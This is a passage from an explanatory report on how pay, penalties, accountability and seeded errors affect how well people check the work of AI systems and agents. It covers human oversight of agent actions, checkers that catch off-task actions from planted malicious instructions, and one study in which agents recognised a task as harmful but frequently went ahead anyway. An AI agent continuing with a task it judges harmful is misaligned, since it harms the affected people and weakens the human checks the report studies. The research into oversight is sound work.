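|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal to 1 | 19 | 50% | 9 | 5 |
| A miss costs 10 | 3.5 | 15% | 27 | 54 |
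| A false alarm costs 10 | 105 | 85% | 1 | 0 |
| Any wrong judgement costs 10 | 19 | 50% | 9 | 5 |

A higher penalty for misses triples the number of errors caught and multiplies false alarms by more than ten, although the reviewer is no better at telling wrong actions from correct ones. The extra false alarms are worth accepting if a miss really is that harmful. A fine for every wrong judgement, however, does not change β, because it penalizes misses and false alarms equally.

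Such a fine could still help, because any penalty makes closer reading more worthwhile. The rule takes d′ as fixed, but a reviewer can often raise it by reading more closely. In the acceptance rule described earlier, a penalty counts exactly as much as a bonus of the same size. A penalty for misses can therefore increase both checking and suspicion.

### Ten cents to win or lose

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) put both a reward and a penalty on people's answers. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. Some could also see advice from a language model that the researchers chose because it got nearly all of these questions wrong.

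In the last three of their five studies, half of the participants earned $0.10 for each correct answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The other participants' pay did not depend on their answers. The researchers explained the payments once, at the start, in Study 2, and reminded participants of them with every question in Studies 3 and 4. Participants had to ask for the advice in Studies 2 and 3, but it appeared automatically in Study 4.

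The table gives the results for people who had access to the advice, without and then with money at stake.

| Study | People (all groups) | Times they asked for advice, of six | Correct answers | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 812 | 5.4 → 4.9 | 10% → 17% | 1% → 2% |
| 3 | 843 | 5.3 → 4.5 | 11% → 16% | 2% → 8% |
| 4 | 853 | Shown automatically | 7% → 14% | 1% → 7% |

Every change in the table is statistically significant except the increase in how often people declined in Study 2. People with money at stake asked for advice less often, which probably explains some of the improvement in Studies 2 and 3. It cannot explain the improvement in Study 4, where nobody could avoid the advice, so people there must have overruled an answer on their screen.

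They did not overrule it often enough. Without any AI advice, people answered about 27% of the questions correctly in Study 4, with or without money at stake. Seeing the advice cut this to 7%, and the payments brought it back up to 14%, so they recovered about a third of the loss. (One sentence in the paper says that stakes improved accuracy when advice was unavailable, but the figures show the opposite.)

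Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether people looked up the answers elsewhere. If the payments had led many people to use a search engine, accuracy should also have risen among those without AI advice. It rose from 28% to 33% in Study 2, but did not rise in the two later studies. More likely, people with money at stake relied more on what they already remembered.

The payments also made guessing expensive. In Study 4, people who saw the advice and had money at stake answered about 79% of the six questions wrong, so they lost roughly 39 cents on average, when they could have declined every question and lost nothing.

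Confidence ratings from Study 2 suggest that they kept answering because they thought they were probably right. When the reward and penalty are equal, answering is the better choice for anyone who is more than 50% sure. People with access to the AI rated their confidence at about 74 out of 100, even with money at stake. At that level of confidence, the penalty would have to reach about 28 cents, against the same 10-cent reward, before declining became the better option. Their confidence fits the explanation that convincing work makes people overestimate the AI.

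The experiments can't show what the penalty did on its own, because everyone who could lose money could also win it. The penalty probably contributed more than the reward to the rise in declining, since a reward alone gives people no reason to decline. Marcoccia and colleagues cite older memory research by Koriat and Goldsmith, in which people withheld more answers as errors became more costly. The rise in correct answers could have come from either the reward or the penalty.

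The experiments also don't show whether people became better at telling right advice from wrong. The advice was almost always wrong, so participants had hardly any chances to raise a false alarm. Some may also have doubted that they would actually have to pay, because the most anyone could lose was $0.60, which is more than the base fee of £0.30.

### A trial that changes only the penalty

A trial at Clemson University should come closer to isolating the effect of the penalty. *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives* (Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky, 2026) describes a plan for 400 people to count objects in pictures. Each correct count earns $0.25, and each wrong one costs $0.125, $0.25 or $0.375, depending on the group. Participants do one round of 30 pictures with an AI's suggestions and one without, and can then bid for the AI's help in a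 third round. The AI is right two thirds of the time.

Data collection was due to end on 7 October 2026. The registry entry, last updated on 15 September, gives no results.

Suppose someone counts correctly 78% of the time and would pay five cents to avoid counting. The acceptance rule implies that, with the smallest penalty, they should accept the suggestion of any AI that is right at least 65% of the time, which includes this one. With the largest penalty, the threshold rises to 70%, so they should do the counting themselves.

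But a penalty can also make people rely more on the AI. Chupak and colleagues predict that people will bid more for its help as the penalty rises, because those who think the AI makes them more accurate have more to lose without it. Whether a fine leads to more checking may therefore depend on whether reviewers trust the AI's judgement more than their own. For example, a traveller who has never booked an international flight might trust the agent more when the stakes are higher.

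Every group faces a penalty, so the trial can compare large fines with small ones but can't compare either with no fine. It also has no group with a larger reward instead of a larger fine, so it can't show whether the threat of losing money works better than the prospect of earning it. The planned sample can detect a difference of 1.9 percentage points between working with and without the AI. By the same calculation, a comparison of two penalty groups could reliably detect an effect of the penalty on that difference only if the effect were nearly five points or more.

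The main outcomes on the registry do not include how often people accept a wrong suggestion, which is the most useful figure for reviewers. The researchers should be able to calculate it, because the software records when participants reveal a suggestion and when they click to fill it in.

### Being answerable for the result

People seldom pay a fine for each error they miss at work, but they may have to explain themselves to a manager or client. Psychologists call this accountability. It could make people check more because they expect someone to judge how they decided. It could also make them flag more if they fear blame for a disaster but not for a delay.

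Much of the relevant research predates language models and concerns automation bias, the habit of relying on an automated aid instead of looking for information oneself. This habit can lead to commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation although other information contradicts it, and omission errors, in which a person overlooks a problem because the automation did not report it. Commission errors count as misses in this report.

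According to Marcoccia and colleagues' summary of *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), holding people accountable for accuracy reduced both overreliance and commission errors. Skitka and colleagues attributed this to greater vigilance, but greater suspicion of all advice could also have reduced commission errors.

The result did not clearly hold for airline pilots. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed or gave misleading information. The pilots were used to "glass cockpits", where computers handle much of the navigation and fault-finding. Making some of them accountable for their performance had no significant effect.

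The researchers then compared pilots by how accountable they said they felt. Those who felt more accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments, and they made fewer errors. This comparison was post hoc and not randomized, so those pilots may simply have been more conscientious in general. Still, it suggests a reason for the null result, which is that professional pilots already answer for their mistakes at work, so an experimenter's instructions may have added little. An employee who approves an agent's payments might be in a similar position, but instructions could add much more for a crowdworker who will never meet the researcher.

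Such experiments are uncommon. In an Arizona State University thesis, Wilkins found "surprisingly little research" on accountability when people work with machines, since most studies concern people who answer to other people.

### When the AI is an "employee"

Companies can also weaken a reviewer's sense of responsibility without meaning to. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a finance department whose AI agent, called Heath Ledger, has a job title and monthly performance reviews. The agent matches invoices to orders and recommends whether to pay them, but a human manager has to sign off before the company pays. If the agent recommends paying a bill twice and the manager approves, some people will say that Heath made a mistake.

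Wiles and colleagues tested whether such language changes how well managers check. They surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, and 857 returned about a week later for the experiment. They analysed 813 after excluding 44 who failed an attention check.

Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with built-in errors. These were job descriptions for the human resources managers and budget documents for those in finance. All the managers in a field got the same documents, but the introduction named one of three sources:

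- an AI tool that the manager had used
- ALEX-3, an "AI employee" who reported to the manager and appeared on the department's organizational chart
- Alex, a human employee in the same position

The label made no detectable difference on average. Managers caught 41% of the errors when they thought a tool had written the documents, and the other two groups were within half a percentage point of that. The margin of error was about four points either way, so the experiment could have missed a small effect but probably not a large one.

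The difference appears among the 23% of managers who had said in the survey that their company already listed AI agents on an organizational or workflow chart. The next table compares the two AI labels among these managers.

| Measure | AI tool | Change with "AI employee" label |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 37% | −7 points |
| Share of flags that were real errors | 70% | −8 points |
| F1 score | 0.44 | −0.07 |
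| Asked for another review when this could cost them | 50% | +22 points |
| Responsibility managers took themselves | 51% | −9 points |
| Responsibility they gave the AI | 19% | +8 points |

According to the paper's abstract, the label reduced "error catching by 16%". This figure is the relative fall in the F1 score, which combines the first two rows of the table. The detection rate itself fell by about 19%. Performance in this subgroup did not fall with the human label.

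The managers' detection rate fell, and so did the share of their flags that were right, although the second decline is less certain. This looks more like careless reading than greater leniency, because managers who had only become more lenient would have flagged fewer items, but a larger share of those flags should have been right.

### How much weight can the subgroup bear?

Reports of the study often omit that the drop in error detection comes from managers whose companies already have AI employees. According to BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a study of more than 1,200 managers found that they identified 18% fewer errors when AI was "framed as an employee". It also reports that individual accountability fell by 9 points and the AI's share rose by 8. Those figures are for the subgroup. Across all 813 managers, the corresponding changes were about −1 and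 +3 points, and detection did not change. *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass's article for a research initiative at MIT, does include the qualification.

The subgroup was small, with only about 55 managers per label if it made up 23% of the managers whose documents the researchers could score. The difference between the subgroup and the others is statistically significant for the detection rate, but a sample this small can easily exaggerate an effect.

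It also matters whether the researchers planned this subgroup comparison before they saw the data. *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), the experiment's public registration, lists error detection as a main outcome but does not mention organizational charts. The full analysis plan is not public. Wiles and colleagues justify the comparison by arguing, sensibly, that calling software an employee means little in a company that doesn't treat it as one. They also checked daily AI use, firm size and the technology industry, and none of these showed the same pattern. Even so, companies choose whether to put agents on their charts, and managers at the ones that do may differ in ways that nobody measured.

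The introductions also differed in how long the AI had been in use. Finance managers read that they had "recently started using" the AI tool, but that ALEX-3 had joined their team six months earlier. Managers might reasonably check a newer system more closely. This cannot be the whole explanation, since managers at other companies read the same words and caught no fewer errors, but the difference in timing may have mattered more to people who found the story believable.

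A July 2026 version of the paper, newly subtitled *Evidence on Delegation and Oversight*, reports the same 16% drop for the same subgroup, according to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. The trade publication adds that only the human employee's work got the careful scrutiny one would expect. The March draft gives little support for that, because managers in general caught the same share of errors whether they thought the author was Alex or a tool.

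### Passing the work on

One of the researchers, Matthew Kropp, told Fortune (2026) that people were shifting responsibility to the software, although "there can't actually be accountability for an AI." The results are consistent with this but do not establish it, because managers divided up responsibility after they had finished reviewing. Some may have checked less because they felt less responsible, while others may have done badly and then found it convenient to blame ALEX-3.

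The requests for a second review can also be interpreted in more than one way. Almost every manager wanted one when it was free. The researchers then gave managers who asked for another review three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and took three away if they had caught more. Managers who did not ask kept the tickets they had.

This scheme rewards people for knowing when they have done badly, a skill that accuracy bonuses do not reward directly. Most managers showed little of this skill. With the AI tool label, they caught 41% of the errors on average, so asking was usually profitable, but only 46% asked. Their decisions matched their performance 58% of the time.

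Managers in the subgroup caught only about 30% of the errors when the AI was labeled an employee, so most of them were right to want another reviewer. Wiles, however, told HCAMag that managers with an AI employee were "kicking it down the road". The paper's appendix shows that the managers' decisions about whether to ask for another review matched their performance about 17 points more often with the employee label than with the tool label. They may not have known how badly they had done, because when most reviews are poor, anyone who asks more often will be right more often. A company might still prefer a manager who checks badly and asks for help to one who checks slightly better and approves the document alone. That depends on whether the second reviewer reads the document or assumes that the first one did.

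*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) argues that pairing employees with AI can make them seem mainly responsible for an error, even when the AI caused it. This is consistent with the experiment with managers, because the responsibility people feel while checking can differ from the responsibility others assign to them afterwards. If the two differ, the threat of blame does little to prevent errors, because reviewers don't feel it until something has gone wrong.

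Wiles recommends that every agent have a human owner who answers for its mistakes. Her experiment did not test this, since it did not compare managers who were told they would be held responsible with managers who were told they would not. The instruction alone had no significant effect on the pilots, which is a reason for caution. A company that wants more careful checking would probably have to do more than name a manager as the agent's owner. It could, for example, review a sample of approved payments with the person who approved them.

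## Does it help to pay only where human checking is worth most?

A bonus on every item pays people to check a lot of work that was already right. Holstein and colleagues tried offering a bonus only where the AI's confidence in its answer was low. People accepted far fewer of the AI's suggestions, and the reported accuracy was one percentage point higher than without a bonus. The fall in acceptance is too large to be due to chance, but chance could easily explain the gain in accuracy.

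### How large should the bonus be?

Under the acceptance rule, the effort of working alone makes people accept an AI that is less accurate than they are. Holstein and colleagues add a bonus, θ, for people who decline the AI's suggestion, work out their own answer and get it right. A person who is right with chance h collects the bonus with the same chance, so working alone is now worth

h(g + b) − b − c + hθ.

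Accepting is worth the same as before. It is therefore the better choice when

a ≥ h + (hθ − c)/(g + b).

The effort no longer matters when hθ = c, so the bonus that exactly offsets it is θ = c/h.

The person in the earlier example is right 85% of the time and would give up 1p to avoid working alone. The right bonus for them is 1p ÷ 0.85, or about 1.2p, and with it they should accept only an AI that is right at least 85% of the time. Someone who finds the work equally tiresome but is right only half the time needs a 2p bonus.

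An employer rarely knows either number, and a bonus that is too large does harm. If the more accurate person could earn the 2p bonus on top of a 6p reward, the threshold would rise to about 97%, and they would earn more by ignoring an AI that is right 95% of the time.

### The experiment with distorted images

The experiment had 180 participants from Prolific, 60 in each of three groups. They had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images into 16 categories. Each screen showed the AI's answer and one of four confidence levels. Participants could accept the answer or choose to "solve" the image, which opened a grid of categories that no longer showed the AI's answer.

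Holstein and colleagues picked ten images on which people and the AI do about equally well, ten on which the AI does better and ten on which people do better. The AI was right on 15 of the 30 images.

| Group | Correct answer accepted from the AI | Correct answer after choosing "solve" |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 6p | 6p |
| Flat bonus | 3p | 6p |
| Targeted bonus, AI confidence below 50% | 3p | 9p |
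| Targeted bonus, AI confidence 50% or more | 3p | 3p |

Everyone could earn at most £1.80 in this way, plus a fee of £1.

The researchers set the flat bonus so that two extreme strategies would pay the same. At their estimate of 20 seconds per image, someone who solved everything would finish 15 images, get half right and earn 7.5 × 6p = 45p. Someone who accepted everything would finish all 30, get 15 right and earn 15 × 3p = 45p.

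People were much faster than that. The flat-bonus group chose "solve" for most images and still finished about 27, or one every 11 seconds. Solving therefore paid far better than accepting, and the bonus was probably too large.

The design also changed several things at once. Both bonus groups earned half as much as the other groups for accepting a correct answer, and the targeted bonus was twice the size of the flat one. Comparing the two bonus groups therefore cannot separate any effect of targeting from that of the larger bonus.

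### What the bonuses changed

| Measure | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers accepted | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy, all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people do better | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy where the AI does better | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Accuracy where they do equally well | 61.3% | 60.1% | 59.9% |
| Images finished, of 30 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
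| Chose "solve" but gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |

People in the targeted group accepted 10% of the AI's answers when a bonus was available and 45% when it was not.

But acceptance is a doubtful measure of overreliance here, because the bonus paid people for pressing the other button. The ten images on which people do better than the AI are more informative, because the way the researchers selected them implies that the AI was wrong on all ten. People without a bonus accepted 22% of these wrong answers, compared with 15% in the flat group and 13% in the targeted group. This fall is much smaller than the one in the table.

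It also shows that people were already willing to distrust the AI. Without any bonus, they rejected nearly four fifths of these wrong answers but chose the right category only half the time, because many rejected the AI's mistake and then made a different one.

Acceptance fell most on the images where the AI does better, from 73% to 30% with the flat bonus and to 52% with the targeted one. Holstein and colleagues count this as underreliance, yet accuracy on these images did not fall. Most people who chose "solve" on them must have reached the AI's correct answer anyway, so they mainly lost time.

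The targeted group reported a higher mental workload than the group without a bonus. It also finished fewer images, although only the difference between the two bonus groups is clearly more than chance. Multiplying the images finished by the accuracy gives about 16.3 correct answers per person without a bonus, 17.0 with the flat bonus and 15.4 with the targeted one. The targeted group gave the fewest correct answers despite being the most accurate. An employer with a queue of agent actions awaiting approval would have to decide whether accuracy or the number of correct answers matters more.

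### Copying the AI's answer

Participants who chose "solve" had just seen the AI's answer, and they could enter it again and still earn the bonus. In the flat group, they could therefore raise their pay from 3p to 6p with a few seconds of clicking whenever the AI was right.

Holstein and colleagues call this gaming, and their measure of it rose from 17% without a bonus to 45% with the flat one. But the measure also counts honest agreement. The AI was right on half of the images, so someone who solved all 30 and recognised most of the ones the AI got right would match it more than 40% of the time without copying. The low figure without a bonus is also unsurprising, because people who agreed with the AI had no reason to press "solve" when there was no bonus.

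Some participants admitted choosing "solve" for the money. One said they took the extra payment when they were "pretty sure and the AI backed it up". This person may well have looked at the image properly, but the employer paid twice as much for an answer it would have received anyway.

Targeting the bonus makes copying the AI less attractive, because copying is safest where the AI is most confident, and the bonus pays nothing there. Some temptation remains, because at the AI's second-lowest confidence level, where it is typically right three times in eight, copying its answer still earns an average of 2.25p from the 6p bonus.

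Similarly, if the bonus rewarded reviewers of agent actions for specifying a correct action by hand, they could reject the agent's correct flight booking and enter the same one themselves.

### Do the accuracy results hold up?

The reported statistics for accuracy are far stronger than a study of this size could produce. In an ordinary comparison of two groups of 60, the test statistic t is about d × √30, where d is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the typical spread between people. A result usually counts as significant when t is about 2 or more.

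Accuracy was lower in the flat group, with d = 0.10. That should give a t of about 0.5, but Holstein and colleagues report 6.0. For the targeted bonus, they report a d of 0.09 and a t of 5.0.

They gave more weight to participants whose results were more precise, but this cannot explain such a large gap. The group without a bonus classified about 1,500 images in total. Even if each answer had come from a different person, a difference of one percentage point would give a t-statistic of only about 0.6.

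A likely explanation is that the test counted the weights as numbers of participants. Each participant's weight was roughly the number of images finished divided by p(1 − p), where p is the share they got right. For a typical participant this is 25 ÷ (0.64 × 0.36), or about 108. Some software uses the total weight as the sample size, including the weighted t-test in statsmodels, a Python statistics library, according to its documentation. Sixty people would then count as about 6,500, and a d of 0.10 would give a t of 5.7. Holstein and colleagues do not name their software, so this is a reconstruction, but it comes close to both reported values.

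The weighting also shifts the averages. For acceptance, someone who accepted one answer in 25 had more than six times the weight of someone who accepted half, before a cap on the most extreme weights, so the averages lean towards people who rarely accepted. Averaging the published figures for the three kinds of image gives acceptance rates of 48% with no bonus, 21% with the flat bonus and 33% with the targeted bonus, instead of 51%, 13% and 20%. The same calculation gives accuracies of 64.2%, 64.1% and 68.1%, so the targeted bonus appears to add four percentage points instead of one, and the flat bonus no longer appears to reduce accuracy.

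The fall in acceptance is still clear despite all this. Its effect size (d) is between 1.3 and 1.6, which gives a t-statistic of 7 to 9 even when each person counts only once.

The seven-point gain where people do better matters most for catching errors, but it is less certain. Its d of 0.25 gives a t of about 1.4, or about 2.3 if every answer is treated as independent, which overstates the evidence. The gain is plausible, but a study with 60 people per group can reliably detect only effects about twice as large. *Human-AI Complementarity* also gives reason for caution, because its accuracy bonus produced no clear overall gain on the sentences where the AI was least confident.

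### What targeting would need with an agent

Holstein and colleagues could use images with known answers to adjust their AI's confidence until it roughly matched how often the AI was right. To target a bonus at an agent's actions, an employer would need a similarly adjusted confidence score for each action before the reviewer sees it.

An agent's stated confidence midway through a task is a poor guide to which runs most need human checking. In *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), five models researched hard questions and stated their confidence at every step. Halfway through, confidence averaged 77%, although only 31% of the runs succeeded. When a successful run was compared with a failed one, the successful run had the higher confidence at most 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A bonus for checking every run with confidence below 80% at that point would have covered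 only 62% of the failures.

Li and colleagues think this happens because agents often abandon one line of search for another, so their early confidence is about a path they later drop. Confidence was more informative in coding tasks, where actions leave lasting changes. It was also more informative at the end of a run, but that is too late to prevent a mistaken flight booking. These figures are also for whole runs, and predicting whether a particular action is wrong could be easier or harder.

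Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, found that stated confidence did not consistently predict failure better than a baseline that used only the step number. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also reports confidence well above the actual success rate, but describes it as useful for ranking. An overconfident agent would seldom state confidence below the fixed 50% cut-off, so an employer could instead offer the bonus on the tenth of actions with the lowest confidence.

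Training can make an agent's stated confidence more informative. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small model for stating confidence that matched how its runs ended. The chance that it gave higher confidence to a step from a successful run than to one from a failed run rose from about 50% to between 68% and 85% in three simulated environments. But in two of them, the position of the step and the length of the output predicted success at least as well. A reviewer also needs the agent to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, and the trained agent was worse at this than at recognising tasks it would fail.

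A separate checker may do better. Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *When Actions Go Off-Task*, built one that compares each proposed action with the user's request before it runs. On 2,264 actions that people had labelled, the best version flagged 77% of those that strayed from the request and about 7% of the others. Suppose that 50 of an agent's next 1,000 actions are off task. At those rates, the checker would flag 38 of them along with about 65 correct actions. Reviewers would then find an error in more than a third of the actions that carried a bonus, instead of one in twenty. The other 12 errors would carry no bonus at all. (More than half of the off-task actions in the test came from malicious instructions planted on screen, so the rates for ordinary mistakes may differ.)

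Those 12 errors are the main weakness of targeting. After an agent misreads "tomorrow" as Wednesday, all its later steps may look sound. In *SEAM* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, agents judged that they should stop in 29% to 45% of harmful tasks when the decisive fact was in the record they were viewing, but in only 2% to 14% when they had read it in an email several screens earlier. Agents that reasoned at length recognised the harm far more often, though they frequently went ahead anyway. Asking agents whether they should stop could therefore help an employer choose what a person should check, even when the agents don't stop.

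A targeted bonus may also make people less careful with confident mistakes, because an action without a bonus looks safe. In a fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people already made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. The image experiment showed no loss of accuracy where there was no bonus, but its AI's confidence was well calibrated. With an overconfident agent, some of the reward would have to cover actions that look safe. One way to do this is to seed errors, which *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proposes and calls sentinel tasks.

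An agent's confidence also doesn't reflect how much a mistake would cost. If an agent is 98% sure of a £2,000 payment and 60% sure of a £10 purchase, the expected losses are £40 and £4. A bonus based on confidence alone would still encourage the reviewer to check the £10 purchase.

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for choosing when to ask a person for confirmation, based on each step's chance of success, the time the person needs to check it and the time the agent needs to redo it. In a study with 48 people, tasks took about 14% less time with this method than when people checked only at the end. Almost all of the benefit came from errors early in a task, and checking along the way took slightly longer when the error came late. The study did not vary pay, so it shows only that choosing when to check can save time. Zhou and colleagues also suggest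 compulsory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems. An employer could likewise offer the bonus on every payment above a certain amount.

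## What happens to incentives when the AI is rarely wrong?

In most of the experiments described so far, the AI was wrong at least one time in five. A good agent may get only one action in a hundred or a thousand wrong. Nearly all of the reviewer's bonuses for correct results then reward the agent's work, so only a very large bonus makes checking worth the effort. Bastani and Cachon (2025) call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

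### Why the bonus has to grow

Suppose that a check costs the reviewer c in time and effort, that the AI is wrong with chance p, and that the check finds and corrects an error with chance q. If the employer pays a bonus B whenever the final result is correct, the checking rule described earlier makes a check worthwhile only if

B ≥ c/(pq).

The table uses a cost of £0.05 per check and a q of 0.8.

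| Error rate | Smallest bonus per correct item | Bonuses per 1,000 items | Errors caught per 1,000 items | Bonuses per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £0.63 | £613 | 80 | £7.66 |
| 1% | £6.25 | £6,238 | 8 | £780 |
| 0.1% | £62.50 | £62,488 | 0.8 | £78,109 |

When errors become ten times rarer, the bonus has to be ten times as large, and the employer pays it on nearly every item. There are also a tenth as many errors to catch, so each one caught costs the employer about a hundred times as much.

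If each uncorrected error costs the employer £1,000 and the error rate is 0.1%, a check takes 5p worth of effort and prevents an average loss of 80p, so it is worthwhile. But the bonuses that would motivate people to check cost more than £62 per item, so the employer is better off leaving the agent unchecked.

On the same figures, a better AI can leave the employer worse off. If the AI's error rate falls from 2% to 1%, the average cost of missed errors falls from £4.00 to £2.00 per item, but the average cost of bonuses rises from £3.11 to £6.24, so the total rises from £7.11 to £8.24. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, rational leaders may therefore delay adopting advanced AI, accept its occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

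The calculation assumes that reviewers care only about money and effort, know how often the AI is wrong, and never spoil a correct result. None of these assumptions is quite true. In the maze experiments, for example, people caught all of the most obvious errors without a bonus.

The assumption that pay cannot fall below zero matters more. Without it, the employer could pay a flat 6.25p per item and fine the reviewer £6.25 for each wrong result. At an error rate of 1%, this would motivate checking as well as the bonus does, at a net cost of 5p per item. At 0.1%, the net cost would be the same, but the fine would have to rise to £62.50, the pay for 1,000 items, and few people would accept a job on those terms.

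There is some evidence that people relax when an AI is good. Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters assessed résumés with an AI's help. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly. Those with the worse AI, which was right 75% of the time, were more alert and critical.

### Can a cleverer pay rule avoid this?

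In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove that the problem is not limited to simple bonuses. Their model rules out penalties. The first theorem covers reviewers who value every pound equally and whose pay rises linearly with the number of correct results. To keep their effort above a given level, the average payment must be at least C/p, where C depends on that level.

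Random audits do not reduce the average payment per item. If the employer verifies only one item in twenty and pays the bonus only on those, the bonus at a 1% error rate has to rise from £6.25 to £125.

The second theorem covers any rule under which more correct results mean more pay, such as a prize for reaching a target or a reward for agreeing with other reviewers. For the same kind of reviewer, the average payment must be at least C × log(1/p). This minimum also grows without limit as errors become rarer, but much more slowly. When the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1/p rises a hundredfold, while log(1/p) only triples.

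The proof also requires a single pay rule to keep people working at every possible error rate. An employer who knows the rate can spend less by paying for large batches. For example, the employer could offer a £75 prize if no more than two wrong results remain in a batch of 1,000 items with an error rate of 1%. A reviewer who checks everything puts in £50 worth of effort, leaves two errors on average, and wins about 68% of the time. A reviewer who accepts everything leaves about ten errors and almost never wins. The prize is just large enough to make checking worthwhile, and it costs the employer an average of 5p per item instead of £6.24.

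Under this scheme, a careful reviewer still earns nothing about a third of the time, and the employer has to know the right answer to all 1,000 items. At an error rate of 0.1%, the batch would need 10,000 items. But the scheme shows that the abstract's claim that the collapse extends to "any payment rule based only on observed task accuracy" is too broad. An employer who can adapt both the rule and the batch size to the error rate can avoid the collapse.

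### Paying for each error found

A simpler solution is to pay reviewers only when they find a real error. At an error rate of 1%, the reward has to be £6.25, the same as the bonus for a correct result. But a careful reviewer earns it on only eight of 1,000 items, so it costs £50 in total instead of £6,238. The theorems do not rule this out, because the payment depends on whether the AI's original answer was wrong, not only on whether the final result is right.

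The employer needs proof that each reported error is real. This is less work than verifying everything, because someone has to confirm only the items that the reviewer flags. A wrong date is easy to confirm, but an expert could need some time to determine whether a ticket breaks an obscure fare rule.

False alarms are a bigger problem. A reviewer who flags all 1,000 items without reading them catches all ten errors and earns £62.50, more than the careful reviewer. Deducting 7p for each false alarm would make flagging everything unprofitable, but by the criterion rule for penalties, the reviewer would still earn the most on average by flagging anything with more than about a 1% chance of being wrong. The employer could deduct more, or pay only when the reviewer also supplies the correct answer.

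The income is also irregular. At an error rate of 1%, someone who checks 100 items has a 45% chance of earning nothing. At 0.1%, the chance is 92%. A checker who also writes the agent's instructions would have a reason to keep them vague, since more errors would mean more rewards.

### Seeding known errors

Yin and colleagues' own remedy is to pay for seeded errors. The employer makes a share ρ of the items wrong and offers a bonus b for each seeded error that the reviewer corrects. If the reviewer can't tell which items these are, a check earns an average of ρqb, so it is worth making when

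b ≥ c/(ρq).

With 5% of the items seeded and the same costs as before, the bonus is £0.05 ÷ (0.05 × 0.8) = £1.25. Out of 1,000 items, 50 contain a seeded error. A careful reviewer catches 40 of them and earns £50. The AI's own error rate does not appear in the formula, so the bonus is the same whether the AI is wrong 10% or 0.1% of the time.

A reviewer looking for seeded errors also catches real ones. At an error rate of 1%, the 950 items without seeded errors contain an average of 9.5 real errors, and the reviewer catches 7.6 of them, at about £6.60 in bonuses per error. At 0.1%, each real error caught costs about £66, compared with £78,109 under the bonus for correct results. The employer also has to pay for making the seeded errors, and one check in twenty produces no useful work because it is spent on a seeded item.

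The mechanism in the paper works the same way but lets reviewers choose how hard to try. Effort e runs from 0 to 1, and a reviewer with effort e corrects an AI error with chance q(e). Each item has the same independent chance, ρ, of being seeded. The reviewer raises e until a little more effort would cost as much as it is expected to earn:

ρ · μ(b) · q′(e) = c′(e).

μ(b) is how much the reviewer values the bonus, and primes mark derivatives with respect to effort. In the simplest version, q(e) = e, the cost of effort is e²/2, and the reviewer values money at face value, which gives e = ρb. With 5% of the items seeded, a bonus of 16 in the model's units produces an effort of 0.8, so the reviewer corrects 80% of the AI's errors.

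Yin and colleagues ran their experiments on simulated reviewers rather than people. These reviewers chose their effort as the model predicts and labelled data from a survey about political messages and a study of proteins. The goal was a precise statistical estimate rather than an error-free set of answers. For the same precision, the seeded scheme cost about 80% less on the survey data and 70% less on the protein data than three schemes without seeding. It still did better than those schemes on the survey data when the simulated reviewers made only 25% to 75% of the effort the employer expected.

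In these simulations, the scheme still works when people respond only weakly to the bonus, but the simulations assume that people respond to it at least a little. Research on rare targets gives some idea of how real people weigh the chance of a target against the reward.

### Do people miss errors because they are rare?

Psychologists have mostly studied this with visual search, in which people look for something like a gun in an X-ray image. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those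 that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

People miss more targets when targets are rare, mostly because they adopt a stricter criterion for reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes this reluctance as a consistent finding, with little change in people's ability to recognise a target. This is dangerous if a miss means a bomb on an aircraft or a large payment to the wrong account.

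Feedback can make people even more reluctant to report problems. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments on road hazards and abnormal blood cells in which rarity made people more reluctant only when they learned after each decision whether they had been right. Most of the time, they learned that they had been right to report nothing. A reviewer gets the same feedback whenever an approved action turns out fine. Pay and feedback helped Shaw and Nave's participants, whose chatbot was wrong about half the time, but they might therefore help less with an agent that is rarely wrong.

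### What larger rewards changed

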